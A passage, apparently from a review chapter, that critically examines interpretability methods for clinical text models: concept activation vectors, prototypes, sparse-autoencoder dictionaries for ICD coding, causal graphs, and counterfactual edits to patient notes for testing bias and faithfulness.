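| Method | What the researchers used it for | Does it explain the whole model? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | Breast cancer diagnosis from mammography reports | In part: it relates the findings that go into a neural network |
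| Logistic regression | Finding patients with a given condition | Yes, if people can understand its inputs |
| Opinion aggregator | Grouping answers to questions about COVID-19 | No, it organises the output |
| Case-based reasoning | Recommending text for radiology reports | No, it justifies one output by similar past cases |
| Interactive classification | Sorting research papers on diabetes | No, it helps a user to guide the sorting |

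Only logistic regression clearly meets the definition. Ferté and colleagues used it in PheVis, an algorithm for computational phenotyping. *When algorithms infer gender* defines this task as using diagnosis codes, prescriptions, notes and other record data to identify patients with particular characteristics or conditions. The coefficients apply to every patient, but they explain the model only as far as its inputs are clear. If another program first condenses the notes into a score, the coefficient on that score doesn't show which words produced it.

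The opinion aggregator combines BERT with k-means clustering, which groups similar items. The groups may help a reader who faces hundreds of answers, but they don't show how BERT arrived at any answer. In case-based reasoning, a single retrieved case is a local explanation, but examining which past cases the system retrieves across many patients could support a global one.

Some methods that Huang and colleagues classify as local could also count as global. They list SHAP as local in their table but describe it in their discussion as able to provide both local and global explanations. They also list t-SNE as local, although one t-SNE plot can show the vectors of thousands of words from many notes. The count of five papers therefore depends on how a global explanation is defined. None of the five is among the three papers that evaluated their explanations, and only the PheVis paper came with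 public code.

### Testing for a concept

A hospital may have a specific question about a model, such as whether its risk score responds to signs of infection. No single input stands for infection, so a ranking of inputs doesn't answer the question directly. Mincu and colleagues adapted testing with concept activation vectors, a method from image recognition, to answer such questions for health records.

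1. They chose a concept and two groups of patients. For the effect of NSAIDs, a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys, the first group had normal kidney function, received an NSAID and then developed kidney injury. The control group developed kidney injury without receiving an NSAID first.
2. They ran the trained network on both groups and recorded the numbers in one of its internal layers, called activations.
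3. They trained a linear classifier to tell the groups apart by their activations. Its coefficients, scaled to length 1, form a vector $v_C$ that points from the control group towards the concept.
4. They checked that the classifier did better than classifiers trained on shuffled group labels. If it didn't, they had no evidence that the layer represented the concept.
5. For each patient, they computed the sensitivity
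$$S_C = \nabla h(a) \cdot v_C,$$
where $a$ is the vector of activations and $h$ is the part of the network that turns them into a predicted risk. A positive value means that a small step towards the concept raises the risk. Combining the values over many patients gives a global explanation.

For instance, if a layer had two activations, with a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) and a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity would be 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. A step of 0.1 towards the concept would raise the predicted risk by about 0.018.

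Steps 4 and 5 address different questions, because a network can represent a concept without using it for the prediction. Similarly, a vector in a coding model can contain a drug name that is irrelevant to the code.

Mincu and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data in which one pattern determined the first label and another determined the second. The sensitivities matched this design, with the network's prediction of each label responding to the pattern that determined it and hardly at all to the other. Researchers can rarely check an explanation against a known answer like this, although the patterns were much simpler than those in hospital records.

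On MIMIC-III, the network predicted kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.798. It responded strongly to the concept of kidney injury itself, which was a sanity check. It also responded to a concept built from antibiotic prescriptions, a stand-in for severe infection, although the classifier for this concept was only 61% to 65% accurate. The concept for NSAIDs, a class of painkillers, had a small and less consistent effect on the predictions. Mincu and colleagues can't tell whether the network made little use of NSAIDs or whether the concept's vector represented them badly.

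Patients' sex was not an input to the network, and no classifier for it did significantly better than chance. Mincu and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that the network ignores sex, because the groups may have been too varied or the time window wrong.

The method's weak point is the choice of examples. If patients on antibiotics are also older, the vector may partly represent age. Mincu and colleagues therefore matched the groups on age, length of stay and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that a confounder could remain. A user could also keep adjusting the groups until the expected concept appears.

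Their network did not process clinical notes, but the five steps could also be applied to text. The developer of a coding model could collect notes that mention prostate cancer only as a past illness and compare them with notes on current cases. The resulting vector would show whether this difference affects the model's prediction of the code for current cancer. The developer could do the same for notes with and without a clinic's template, but someone would have to suspect the template first, because the method only tests concepts that people define.

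### Comparing patients with prototypes

Another approach is to build a model that compares each patient with typical cases. In a prototypical network, each diagnosis has a prototype, a vector that represents a typical case. The model converts a new patient's data into a vector and gives a diagnosis a higher score the closer that vector is to its prototype. The prototypes are the same for all patients, so they describe what the model treats as typical of each diagnosis.

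van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, combined this idea with label-wise attention to predict diagnoses from clinical text. Their model, ProtoPatient, bases its predictions on parts of the note that resemble prototypical patients. They report that it outperformed existing models on two public datasets and that doctors found its explanations valuable. That is evidence of plausibility. It is easy to see why doctors would like the format, since they often reason from earlier patients themselves.

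A prototype is a list of numbers, so a display has to show something readable instead, such as a passage from the most similar training patient. The doctor may see a different similarity from the one the model computed. For example, the doctor might notice that both patients have heart failure, when the model placed them close together because their notes came from the same ward. ProtoPatient also uses label-wise attention, so the earlier doubts about whether highlighted words are the real source of a vector's content apply here too.

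Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) argue in *DILA* that prototypes are impractical for ICD coding. They say that displaying real patients raises privacy concerns, that each of the tens of thousands of codes needs a diverse set of examples, and that people have to design these sets. Manual design is less of a problem for models that learn their prototypes from data, but the objections about privacy and the number of codes are harder to answer. For a rare code, the "typical" patient would be little more than a description of two or three real people.

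### Splitting vectors into features

Dictionary learning doesn't require anyone to name the concepts in advance. Wu, Wu and Sun used it in both of their 2024 papers on medical coding, *Beyond Label Attention* and *DILA*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each token's vector as a combination of a few features and is trained to rebuild the original vector from them.

Their encoder, the same type of medical transformer as in PLM-ICD, gives each token a vector $t$ of 768 numbers. The autoencoder computes the strength of 6,144 features:

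$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(t - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat t = b_d + \sum_i f_i h_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned parameters, $h_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\hat t$ is the rebuilt vector. Training minimises the average over tokens of

$$\lVert t - \hat t \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them are zero for any given token. If the autoencoder could rebuild a vector equally well from one feature with strength 1 or from four features with strength 0.5, the penalty would be $\lambda$ in the first case and $2\lambda$ in the second, so training would favour the single feature. DILA's loss also includes a small penalty on the squared strengths. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu and colleagues also tried a second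 version, SPINE, which discourages strengths between 0 and 1.

This loss includes no medical information, but researchers hope that a direction the autoencoder uses repeatedly will correspond to something a person can recognise. For one SPINE feature, the tokens that activate it most strongly all come from mentions of atrial fibrillation, including the abbreviations "afib" and "a fib". Another feature responds most strongly to a mixture of words with no discernible theme.

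### Naming the features

To find out what a feature represents, Wu and colleagues list the tokens on which it is strongest. For DILA, they gave these lists to OpenBioLLM, a language model trained on medical text. When they asked whether a list had a medical theme, the model always answered yes. So they gave it four items from the list and one random item, and asked which didn't belong. If it chose correctly, they asked it to name the feature in eight words or less. Two medical experts took the same test for 100 features.

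| Source of the lists | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Language model, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DILA's features | 67% | 69% | 58% |
| The 768 numbers inside PLM-ICD's attention layer | 43% | 42% | 34% |
| Random tokens | 23% | 19% | 19% |

The features are clearly easier to recognise than the raw numbers in the attention layer. The language model passed 3,524 features, but a guess has a one in five chance of being right. Around 600 of those passes would be due to chance if the model guessed whenever it found no theme.

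*Beyond Label Attention* includes a tougher comparison, against an encoder with random, untrained parameters. In a similar test, experts found the odd one out for 44% of that encoder's features, compared with 49% for the standard autoencoder and 56% for SPINE. With 100 features per method, the five-point difference between the random encoder and the standard autoencoder could easily be chance. The tokens that score highest along almost any direction may have something in common, because the text encoder has already placed similar words near each other. Part of what makes the features readable would then come from the text encoder and not from dictionary learning.

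The names are mostly reasonable. The experts agreed with 83% and 92% of the names they checked, but they checked only features that the language model had already passed. The names they rejected were often imprecise, such as "knee amputation" when the text said "above knee amputation". The language model invented one name, interpreting the unexplained fragment "ig ris" as injections of insulin glargine. It also missed themes that depend on medical knowledge, such as the connection between heavy blood loss and banding, a way to stop bleeding.

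### Linking features to codes

The two papers connect features to codes in different ways. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu and colleagues left the coding model unchanged, removed one feature at a time from the token vectors, and recorded which codes' probabilities fell most. When they removed a feature that responded to "depression" and "psychiatric", the probabilities of codes for depressive disorders fell most.

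For DILA, Wu and colleagues built the connection into the model. Its attention score for token $j$ and code $c$ is

$$s_{jc} = \sum_i f_{ij} A_{ic},$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the token and $A_{ic}$ is a learned number that links the feature to the code. Softmax then turns the scores into weights as usual. Since the strengths are never negative, a larger $A_{ic}$ means that the feature attracts more attention for that code in every note. A developer can sort these numbers for one code, much like the coefficients of a logistic regression. For diabetes codes, the top features include hypoglycaemia, obesity and abnormalities of the pancreas.

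But $A$ replaces $u$, the vector that sets the attention weights, and a separate output layer still performs the function of $z$. A large entry in $A$ shows that a feature attracts attention, but not whether the feature raises or lowers the probability of the code. The matrix is therefore a global explanation of the attention layer, which is a considerable advance on averaged weights, but it doesn't explain the prediction.

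Wu and colleagues tested the matrix by taking the most likely code on each note and setting its entries for all the active features to zero. The code's probability fell by 0.954 on average, and no other code's probability changed. Each code has its own column in the matrix, so the design guarantees the second result, though they present it as a sign of great precision.

The first result is more informative. Without those entries, every token gets the same score, so attention for that code becomes uniform. The shuffling experiments did not establish how much a trained coding model depends on its label-wise weights. DILA evidently depends on them heavily.

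The experts also had to choose, from a feature's name and tokens, which of two sets of codes the matrix linked to it. They were right 73% and 69% of the time for DILA's matrix, and 65% and 60% for the corresponding matrix in PLM-ICD. Random guessing would give 50%. If the experts guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer for fewer than half of DILA's features.

Some of their errors revealed odd associations in the model. Wu and colleagues mention a link between athlete's foot and ovarian cancer, and another between diabetes codes and traumatic brain injury. The procedure code for injecting platelet inhibitors, which prevent blood clots, was linked to Down syndrome, fractures of the shoulder blade and jaundice in newborns. A list like this would help a developer look for shortcuts in the model more directly than any set of highlighted notes.

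Fixing the problem was harder. When Wu and colleagues removed seven unrelated features from the code for platelet inhibitors, its false positives fell from 164 to 158 and its false negatives rose from 66 to 68, for a total of four fewer errors out of 230. Perhaps the odd links had little influence on the predictions, which would be consistent with the matrix governing only attention.

DILA's readability didn't reduce its accuracy in a direct comparison with PLM-ICD. On MIMIC-III, DILA had a micro-F1 of 54.9 and a macro-F1 of 27.2, against 54.6 and 26.5 for a PLM-ICD that the same team trained with the same settings. Both models scored well below the 59.6 micro-F1 published for PLM-ICD, a gap the team attributes to the smaller batches that fit on its hardware. The comparison slightly favours DILA because it started from an encoder already trained on ICD coding, while the team's PLM-ICD started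 from one trained on other medical text.

### Attention on words that look irrelevant

Dictionary learning has been most useful so far for explaining why attention highlights words like "and". Wu and colleagues scored 91% on the stop-word test. Using each of the 768 raw numbers as a feature lowers the score to 61%, and using the random encoder lowers it to 37%. The random encoder scores as high as 37% because the test is generous, with ten codes for each active feature. Wu and colleagues also seem to have taken the stop words from the notes they used to link features to codes, which would make the test easier. The other methods had the same advantages, so the difference between 91% and 61% is still good evidence that these words carry medical content.

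The printed examples suggest how the content gets there, since the features respond to some common words almost as strongly as to clinical terms. The feature for failed wound healing, which comes from an earlier version of the autoencoder, is strongest on "dehiscence" (the reopening of a wound) at 0.277, followed by "and" at 0.276 and "first" at 0.275. "Wound", "sex" and "breakdown" are close behind, and the list also includes "service", "name" and "summary". A feature for caesarean sections likewise responds almost equally to "section", "so", "baby" and "unit".

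These features look more like the topic of a passage, or even of a whole note, than the meaning of a word, and the encoder seems to have copied that topic into nearly every position. If so, the attention layer can collect the topic from almost any position, and whether the largest weight falls on "wound" or on "and" makes little difference to the prediction, though it matters a great deal to a coder. Edin and colleagues suspected that similar copying was behind the large weights on asterisks and line breaks.

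Wu and colleagues propose showing coders the feature together with the highlighted word, so that "and" would appear with a label about wound healing. The coder would still have to search the clinical note for the sentence about the wound.

### Steering the model

If a feature represents a concept, adding it should also make the model assign the matching codes. Wu and colleagues gave the model a note made only of padding, raised one feature at a time to a strength of 50, and counted the codes whose probability rose by at least 0.5. With SPINE, 1,353 features produced such a rise in a total of 3,681 codes, nearly all the codes the model can assign. With the standard autoencoder, 928 features did so in 3,449 codes.

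The random encoder also switched on 3,681 codes. Pushing the vectors far enough in almost any direction evidently makes the model assign some code, so the number of codes is a poor measure of feature quality. A good feature should switch on the right codes, so the team repeated the stop-word test using the codes each feature had switched on. SPINE reached 89%, the standard autoencoder 55% and the random encoder 26%. By this measure, SPINE's features control the model in a meaningful way. The standard autoencoder was much less convincing, although it had the best score in the original test.

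Removing dictionary features was also only slightly more precise than deleting whole tokens. The fall in the top code's probability, divided by the total change in the other codes, was 0.326 when the team removed features from the most attended tokens and 0.316 when it removed the tokens themselves. When the team removed features from every token without using attention, the ratio for the standard autoencoder dropped to 0.005, so the method still relies on attention to find the right positions.

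When Wu and colleagues kept only the features and discarded the rest of each vector, the random encoder preserved the prediction better than either trained autoencoder. They describe this as a puzzle for future work, but it casts some doubt on the claim that the features capture what the model needs.

### How far to trust a dictionary

A dictionary isn't a fixed property of the coding model, because another penalty or number of features would produce different entries. The two versions in *Beyond Label Attention* gave substantially different steering results. An earlier attempt, in which the team forgot to filter out the padding, produced many irrelevant features, and about 500 features accounted for much of the effect on predictions. The main comparisons between methods still came out in the same order, which is some reassurance about the approach, but less about whether one particular feature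 is real. A hospital that wants to know that could train several dictionaries on the same model and trust only the features that recur.

A rebuilt vector also never matches the original exactly. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by running the coding model on rebuilt vectors, and its F1 score fell from 0.262 to 0.258, or to 0.260 with SPINE. The drop in overall accuracy is small, but the missing part could still matter for particular codes. The team notes that far fewer features have a strong effect than there are codes affected, so the features probably represent broad concepts rather than the fine distinctions between codes.

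DILA avoids the loss in accuracy because it uses the features only to set the attention weights and then averages the original vectors. But this means the prediction can draw on content that is not in the dictionary.

Using a language model to name features is easier to defend. Wu and colleagues point out that experts have no time to read thousands of lists, and a wrong name does no harm if someone checks it before acting on it. A developer could first check features with large effects on common codes or with suspicious links. The names still need a better test, because the experts in the matching experiment saw the tokens along with the name and could have missed a misleading one. Asking experts to judge from the name alone which notes should activate the feature would show whether the name is accurate.

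Both dictionaries also describe only the encoder's output, so they can't show which of its twelve layers put a feature into a vector. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the last layer alone can't explain the model's behaviour, and suggest tracing circuits, the groups of connected components that carry out a particular computation. According to the DILA paper, researchers have mostly traced circuits for simple tasks with few possible outputs, and doing so often takes too much computation for a model that reads thousands of tokens and chooses among thousands of codes.

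## Causal models and causal tests of explanations

Wu and colleagues ran a causal experiment on a coding model when they removed a feature from its vectors and recorded which probabilities fell. Huang and colleagues recommend causality as a way to make healthcare models more interpretable, but they do not distinguish the causes of a model's prediction from the causes of a patient's illness, which can be quite different. They describe the aim of causal deep learning as finding the relationships that determine a model's decisions, and a few sentences later they give the example of doctors who need to know whether a new drug improves patients' outcomes.

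The causes of a model's prediction can differ from the causes of the patient's disease. Suppose a doctor prescribes metformin for a patient's type 2 diabetes and names the drug in the discharge summary, and a coding model then assigns the code for diabetes. The word "metformin" may well have caused the prediction, and if so, a faithful explanation of the prediction must include it, even though the drug doesn't cause diabetes. Conversely, obesity contributes to diabetes, but a model may ignore the word "obese".

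Studying the causes of a disease and studying the causes of a model's prediction also require different experiments. Medical researchers cannot give patients diabetes to observe its effects, so they need clinical trials or strong assumptions. A developer can change the clinical note and run the model again to see whether the prediction changes.

### A causal graph from mammography reports

Only one of the 42 papers that Huang and colleagues reviewed uses a causal graph. In *An causal XAI diagnostic model for breast cancer based on mammography reports*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2021) turned written reports into a table of findings and learned a graph of how the findings relate. According to Huang and colleagues, the graph came from a Bayesian network. Chen's team then combined the graph with TabNet, a neural network for tables, and used a graph neural network to pass information between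 connected findings.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on real mammography reports and say that its explanations were closer to clinicians' diagnostic criteria than those of other interpretable methods. Neither their abstract nor the review gives the number of reports, the accuracy of the diagnoses or a measure of how close the explanations were. The data are private and the team released no code.

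Agreement with clinicians' criteria is evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful. To test whether the graph made any difference, the team could give TabNet a graph with the same number of arrows placed at random.

### What a learned graph assumes

A Bayesian network divides the joint probability of all the variables into one factor for each variable, given the variables with arrows pointing to it (its parents):

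$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

An arrow in this formula only describes how the probabilities are divided. Suppose that 20% of the masses in a set of reports are malignant, and that 80% of malignant masses and 10% of benign ones have an irregular edge. With an arrow from malignancy to the edge, the probability of a malignant mass with an irregular edge is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. With the arrow reversed, the calculation starts from the 24% of masses that have irregular edges, two thirds of which are malignant, and the probability is again 0.24 × 2/3 = 0.16. Both graphs fit the data perfectly, although only malignancy can cause the irregular edge. Adding more variables settles the direction of some arrows but usually not all.

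To read the graph causally, researchers also have to assume that no unrecorded factor affects two of the variables, and that variables which look independent are unconnected rather than linked by two effects that cancel out. Statisticians call the latter assumption "faithfulness", which is unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation. The mammography table also records what radiologists wrote, which may differ from what was in the breast. A radiologist who already suspects cancer may describe an edge more carefully, and the arrow would then partly run from the suspicion to the finding.

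Stronger assumptions can make it possible to determine the direction of more causal links. Omatoi, Mohammed and Trujillo (2025) used LiNGAM, which assumes linear relationships, noise that isn't normally distributed, and no causal loops. If $x$ causes $y$ under these conditions, the part of $y$ that a straight line through $x$ can't predict is independent of $x$. Predicting $x$ from $y$ instead leaves a remainder that depends on $y$, and LiNGAM uses this difference to infer the direction.

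Omatoi and colleagues used over 40 features from a breast cancer dataset and found that anti-HER2 therapy after the main treatment increased survival without local recurrence. This is a claim about patients, and it depends on the assumptions behind the analysis. If doctors decide who gets the therapy based partly on something that affects recurrence but isn't in the data, the estimated effect can be wrong.

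*Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (Akagi, Seki and colleagues, 2026) came closer to mixing causal claims about the model with causal claims about patients. The researchers trained a generative model on 400 million entries from the records of over 300,000 patients, then changed a patient's characteristics and had the model simulate what followed. Simulated patients died in hospital more often when they were older or had higher creatinine or C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. This shows directly what affects the model's output. It is weaker evidence about patients, because a model that had only learned that people with high C-reactive protein die more often would give the same result, even if lowering the protein would save nobody.

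The case that graphs of the causes of disease improve interpretability is weak. A graph that doctors recognise may help them choose a model's inputs, and a model based on real causes may work better at another hospital. But diagnosis infers a disease from its effects, so a good diagnostic model should use an irregular edge even though it doesn't cause cancer. Even an accurate causal graph of the patient doesn't show how TabNet used the patient's data.

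### Editing one fact in a note

To study the causes of a prediction, a developer intervenes on the note. Suppose a summary lists metformin but never names diabetes.

1. The developer runs the model on the unchanged note, and it gives the code for diabetes a probability of 0.85.
2. They find every mention of metformin, including brand names and the discharge list, and replace each with a drug for an unrelated condition.
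3. They leave every other word as it was and run the same model again. The probability is now 0.40.
4. The difference, 0.45, is the effect of this edit on this note.
5. They repeat the edit on other notes and add a control, such as swapping one unrelated drug for another. If the control changes the probability by only 0.02, the fall of 0.45 isn't just a reaction to an altered medication list.

Deletion tests are a cruder intervention of the same kind, since they leave a gap where an edit supplies a realistic alternative.

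The hidden common causes that are a problem in the mammography graph don't matter here, because the developer decided which notes to change. The reason the model learned to respond to metformin doesn't matter either. If the model always gives the same output for the same text, the difference between its outputs for the original and edited notes is exact. It is still uncertain what the edit represents and whether other notes would give a similar result.

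### Changing a patient's age, gender or ethnicity

Software engineers routinely test programs by changing the input and checking the output, without looking at the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this method, known as behavioural testing, to language models with a tool called CheckList. In a user study, people with the tool found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

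van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, adapted the idea to clinical notes. They took 9,829 test notes from MIMIC-III, cut down to what doctors knew at admission, and made a copy of the whole set for each group. In the "female" set, for example, every patient was a woman. They changed the words for the patient's gender and all the pronouns, and kept the rest of each note. They then averaged the predicted risk of death in hospital for three BERT-type models, which differ only in their pretraining.

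| Patient described as | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 0.117 | 0.229 | 0.326 |
| Female | 0.119 | 0.239 | 0.335 |
| Male | 0.121 | 0.245 | 0.333 |
| African American | 0.116 | 0.239 | 0.329 |
| Asian | 0.118 | 0.238 | 0.330 |
| Hispanic | 0.118 | 0.237 | 0.331 |
| White | 0.119 | 0.235 | 0.329 |
| No ethnicity mentioned | 0.120 | 0.243 | 0.333 |

All three models predicted the lowest risk for patients described as transgender. The training data contained only seven such patients, and van Aken and colleagues suspect that the models learned to predict low risk because these patients were relatively young. If so, the models could underestimate the risk for an older transgender patient.

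The differences are small, at most 0.016 for gender and 0.008 for ethnicity. But these are averages, and the effects on individual patients could be much larger. The table doesn't show, for example, whether an average fall of 0.004 means that every patient's risk fell by 0.004, or that it fell by 0.08 for one patient in twenty and didn't change for the rest.

Mentioning any ethnicity lowered the predicted risk in all three models, so part of the effect may come from adding a word. Comparing two ethnicities avoids this problem. PubMedBERT predicted the same average risk for White and African American patients, while CORe predicted a slightly higher risk for African American patients and BioBERT a slightly lower one. The evidence of bias is clearer for diagnoses. CORe and BioBERT predicted lower probabilities for many conditions when the note contained "African American", which could lead doctors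 to miss a disease.

The experiment also found differences among the three models, even though they ranked patients by risk of death about equally well (areas under the ROC curve between 0.826 and 0.843). CORe's predicted risk followed the patient's age closely, while BioBERT's hardly changed until the note used MIMIC's special label for patients over 90. The models also gave a higher probability of heart rhythm disorders at 73 than at 74, apparently because they treat the two numbers as unrelated words, and an attention highlight on "73" would not have shown this.

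van Aken and colleagues conclude that PubMedBERT, the most accurate model, was also especially sensitive to gender and ethnicity. Their charts of predicted diagnoses support this, but in the mortality table CORe's averages vary more, both in absolute terms and relative to its average risk.

### Newer tests on language models

Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, used the same approach but also edited vital signs such as heart rate. They made 166,731 edited versions of 1,001 MIMIC-IV notes on intensive care patients. Each version has one change to the patient's age, gender, ethnicity or a vital sign, and about 85% of the edits change a vital sign. Eight large language models then predicted death in hospital and length of stay, without training on these tasks.

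Edits to vital signs have an advantage over edits to demographic details because doctors often know which way the prediction should move. If the heart rate rises from 89 to 120 beats per minute, the predicted risk should rise too. The benchmark records how often the most likely answer changes, how often the prediction moves in the expected direction, and whether more severe values have larger effects. The last two measures can detect changes that the first misses, such as a rise in risk from 0.05 to 0.30, which leaves "survives" as the most likely answer. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues found that the models differed substantially in how consistently and proportionally they responded, which ordinary accuracy scores did not show.

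The expected direction of change is a medical judgement, and it is sometimes debatable. The benchmark classes a systolic blood pressure of 95 as normal and 125 as high, so a model should predict a worse outcome when the value changes from 95 to 125. Many intensive care doctors, however, would worry more about the patient at 95.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test for emergency departments that adds one line to a short case description, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured; no coverage for medical services", and leaves the symptoms and vital signs unchanged. The original case has no such line, so a change in the triage level could be a response to the presence of an extra line rather than to its content. Comparing "uninsured" with "insured" would be a cleaner test.

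Researchers can also ask the model to write the edit. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which shares a main title with the CheckList paper, a language model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would lead to a different answer. For a question about a loading dose of heparin, MedGemma 27B changed the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which the researchers judged valid. In another case, it changed the patient from a man to a woman, which they judged invalid.

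The model's instructions for writing the edited case named the target answer, so its second answer may follow those instructions rather than the edit. Giving the edited case to a fresh copy of the model, without naming the target, would show whether the edit itself affects the answer.

### Impossible patients

The facts in a clinical note depend on one another, so editing one can create a patient who couldn't exist. If van Aken and colleagues' procedure changes "he" to "she" in a note about prostate cancer, the result is a woman with prostate cancer. *DeVisE* uses a lowest bin of 1 to 70 for systolic pressure and leaves the rest of the note unchanged, so a blood pressure of 130/75 can become 60/75, even though diastolic pressure can't be higher than systolic. A model that responds strangely to such a note may be reacting to the contradiction.

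The same problem arises with diabetes. Suppose a summary names type 2 diabetes, lists metformin and reports a high HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels. Replacing metformin alone may hardly change the probability of the diabetes code, because the summary still names the diagnosis. If only the diagnosis is removed, the summary still describes a patient whom a doctor would consider diabetic, because the drug and the test result remain.

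A developer can change only one mention of a fact in a clinical note, which measures the effect of those words when everything else stays the same. The developer can also change everything in the note that depends on the fact, which measures how the model would respond to a different patient. Testing whether a highlight on "metformin" is faithful requires the first kind of edit. Testing whether a model disadvantages women may require both, because doctors may also describe women's symptoms differently, and changing the pronouns doesn't change those descriptions.

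Short templates make contradictions less likely. *DeVisE* includes a second version of each note that lists only the variables under study, in shuffled order. But a model may treat a list of eight or nine values differently from a real note, so a result on the template may not apply to real notes.

Experts can also check whether edited records look real. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) reports a blind test with 50 original and 50 generated records of diagnoses, procedures and drugs. A licensed expert and several language models couldn't consistently tell them apart. This is encouraging, but structured records like these are easier to imitate than notes. A record can also look realistic and still be a poor edit of a particular patient's record, for instance if it changes a second disease along with the intended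 one.

### Estimating the effect of a concept

Diabetes is a concept that a note can express through a diagnosis, a drug or a test result. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, define the effect of changing a concept in one text as

$$\text{ICaCE} = f(\tilde x) - f(x),$$

where $x$ is the original text, $\tilde x$ is the version with the concept changed, and $f$ gives the model's predicted probabilities. ICaCE stands for individual causal concept effect. Averaging over many texts gives a global effect, the causal concept effect. If an edit raises the probability by 0.10 in one note and lowers it by 0.10 in another, the average is zero even though the concept mattered in both, so it is worth reporting the individual effects too.

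The edited text $\tilde x$ is hard to obtain. CausaLM (Feder et al., 2021) avoids it by training a copy of the language model so that a concept is hard to recover from its vectors, then comparing the copy's predictions with the original's. However, the copy is a different model, and training may have changed more than the one concept. CausaLM was tested on reviews and template sentences, not on clinical text.

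For CEBaB, a benchmark from 2022, people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts. Researchers could then compare an explanation method's scores with the measured change in the model's output. According to Toker and colleagues, many popular methods did no better than a naive form of matching, which compares the predictions for two existing texts that differ in the concept being tested. CEBaB has no clinical data either, and its short reviews contain far fewer facts that depend on one another than a discharge summary does.

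*LIBERTy* handles dependent facts by specifying how they depend on one another. Its datasets cover disease detection, job applications and workplace violence. Each dataset has a causal graph and an equation for every concept, and a language model turns the values from these equations into text.

An invented version for diabetes might use

$$\text{HbA1c} = 5.3 + 2.5\,D + \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is that patient's individual variation. A second rule prescribes metformin if the HbA1c is at least 6.5%. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a patient with diabetes has an HbA1c of 8.1% and takes metformin. Setting $D$ to 0 while keeping $\varepsilon$ at 0.3 gives an HbA1c of 5.6% and no metformin. The language model then writes both notes from the same template and in the same style, so the second note describes the same person without diabetes.

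To test a text model with realistic edits to clinical notes, researchers need a causal model of how facts about patients affect each other. The measured effect is exact for the causal graph they wrote, but if real doctors prescribe metformin by a different rule from the one in the graph, the edited notes will be slightly wrong. The text is also synthetic, which is why Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver".

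They also measure whether an explanation ranks the effects correctly. If changing metformin lowers the probability by 0.30 and changing aspirin lowers it by 0.05, an explanation that scores them 8 and 3 passes, even though its scores are on a different scale. This test would suit attention, because attention weights don't estimate changes in probability. A researcher could add up the weights on all mentions of each drug in a note, edit each drug in turn, and check whether the drug with more attention has the larger effect.

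Of the methods they compared across five models, matching based on a model fine-tuned for the dataset did best overall, but it still had a lot of room for improvement. They also found that some commercial language models, such as GPT-4o, hardly responded to demographic concepts, possibly because of training to reduce bias. That is reassuring when a model screens job applications, but it could be a fault in medicine, where age and sex change the probability of many diseases.

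### Changing the activations

Editing a note shows that a word affects the model's output, but not how. For example, changing "takes metformin daily" to "takes aspirin daily" might lower the model's probability of diabetes from 0.90 to 0.20. To trace how the word has this effect, a researcher can copy activations from one run of the model into the other.

1. The researcher runs the model on both texts and saves the vectors that the encoder produces for the metformin version.
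2. They run the aspirin version again, but replace the vector at one position with the saved one.
3. They measure how much of the difference of 0.70 returns.

If replacing the vector at the drug's position raises the probability only to 0.35, it restores 21% of the difference. If replacing the vector at "daily" raises it to 0.80, it restores 86%. In that case, the word "metformin" caused the prediction, but most of its influence reached the attention layer through the position of "daily". A highlight on "daily" would mark the correct position but could mislead a reader about which word caused the prediction.

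These numbers are invented, but the same method could be applied to the highlights that Wu and colleagues found on the word "and". To find which nearby words supplied the medical content behind those highlights, a researcher could edit the words one at a time and record which edit changes the vector at "and" the most.

Wu and colleagues also intervened on activations when they removed features from a clinical text model. Even when they removed selected features only from the most attended tokens, the other codes together changed about three times as much as the target code. Mincu and colleagues' concept sensitivities are related but weaker evidence, because they calculated the effect of a tiny change in the activations without running the model on changed patient data.

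Copying a vector from another note can put the network in a state that no real note would produce. This is less likely when the two notes differ in only one fact. The shares restored at different positions need not add up to 100%, because the same information may pass through the network along several paths.

The case for causal methods is much stronger for finding the causes of a prediction than for finding the causes of disease. A faithful explanation has to identify what determined the output, and an intervention measures that directly. But interventions don't make the model any simpler, and the developer learns only about the edits they thought to try. Huang and colleagues also hope for causal reasoning inside large language models, and cite work that tests how well such models understand cause and effect. That ability is separate from basing predictions on the right causes, since a language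 model could correctly explain that metformin doesn't cause diabetes and still assign the diabetes code because the word "metformin" was in the text.

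## Attention and written reasons in large language models

A large language model can assign the diabetes code and write "the patient takes metformin and has a high HbA1c" as its reason. A coder can read that sentence and check it against the note in seconds. But the model generates it the same way as any other text, so it needs testing as much as a highlighted word does before anyone treats it as the cause of the prediction.

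### What changes when a model generates text

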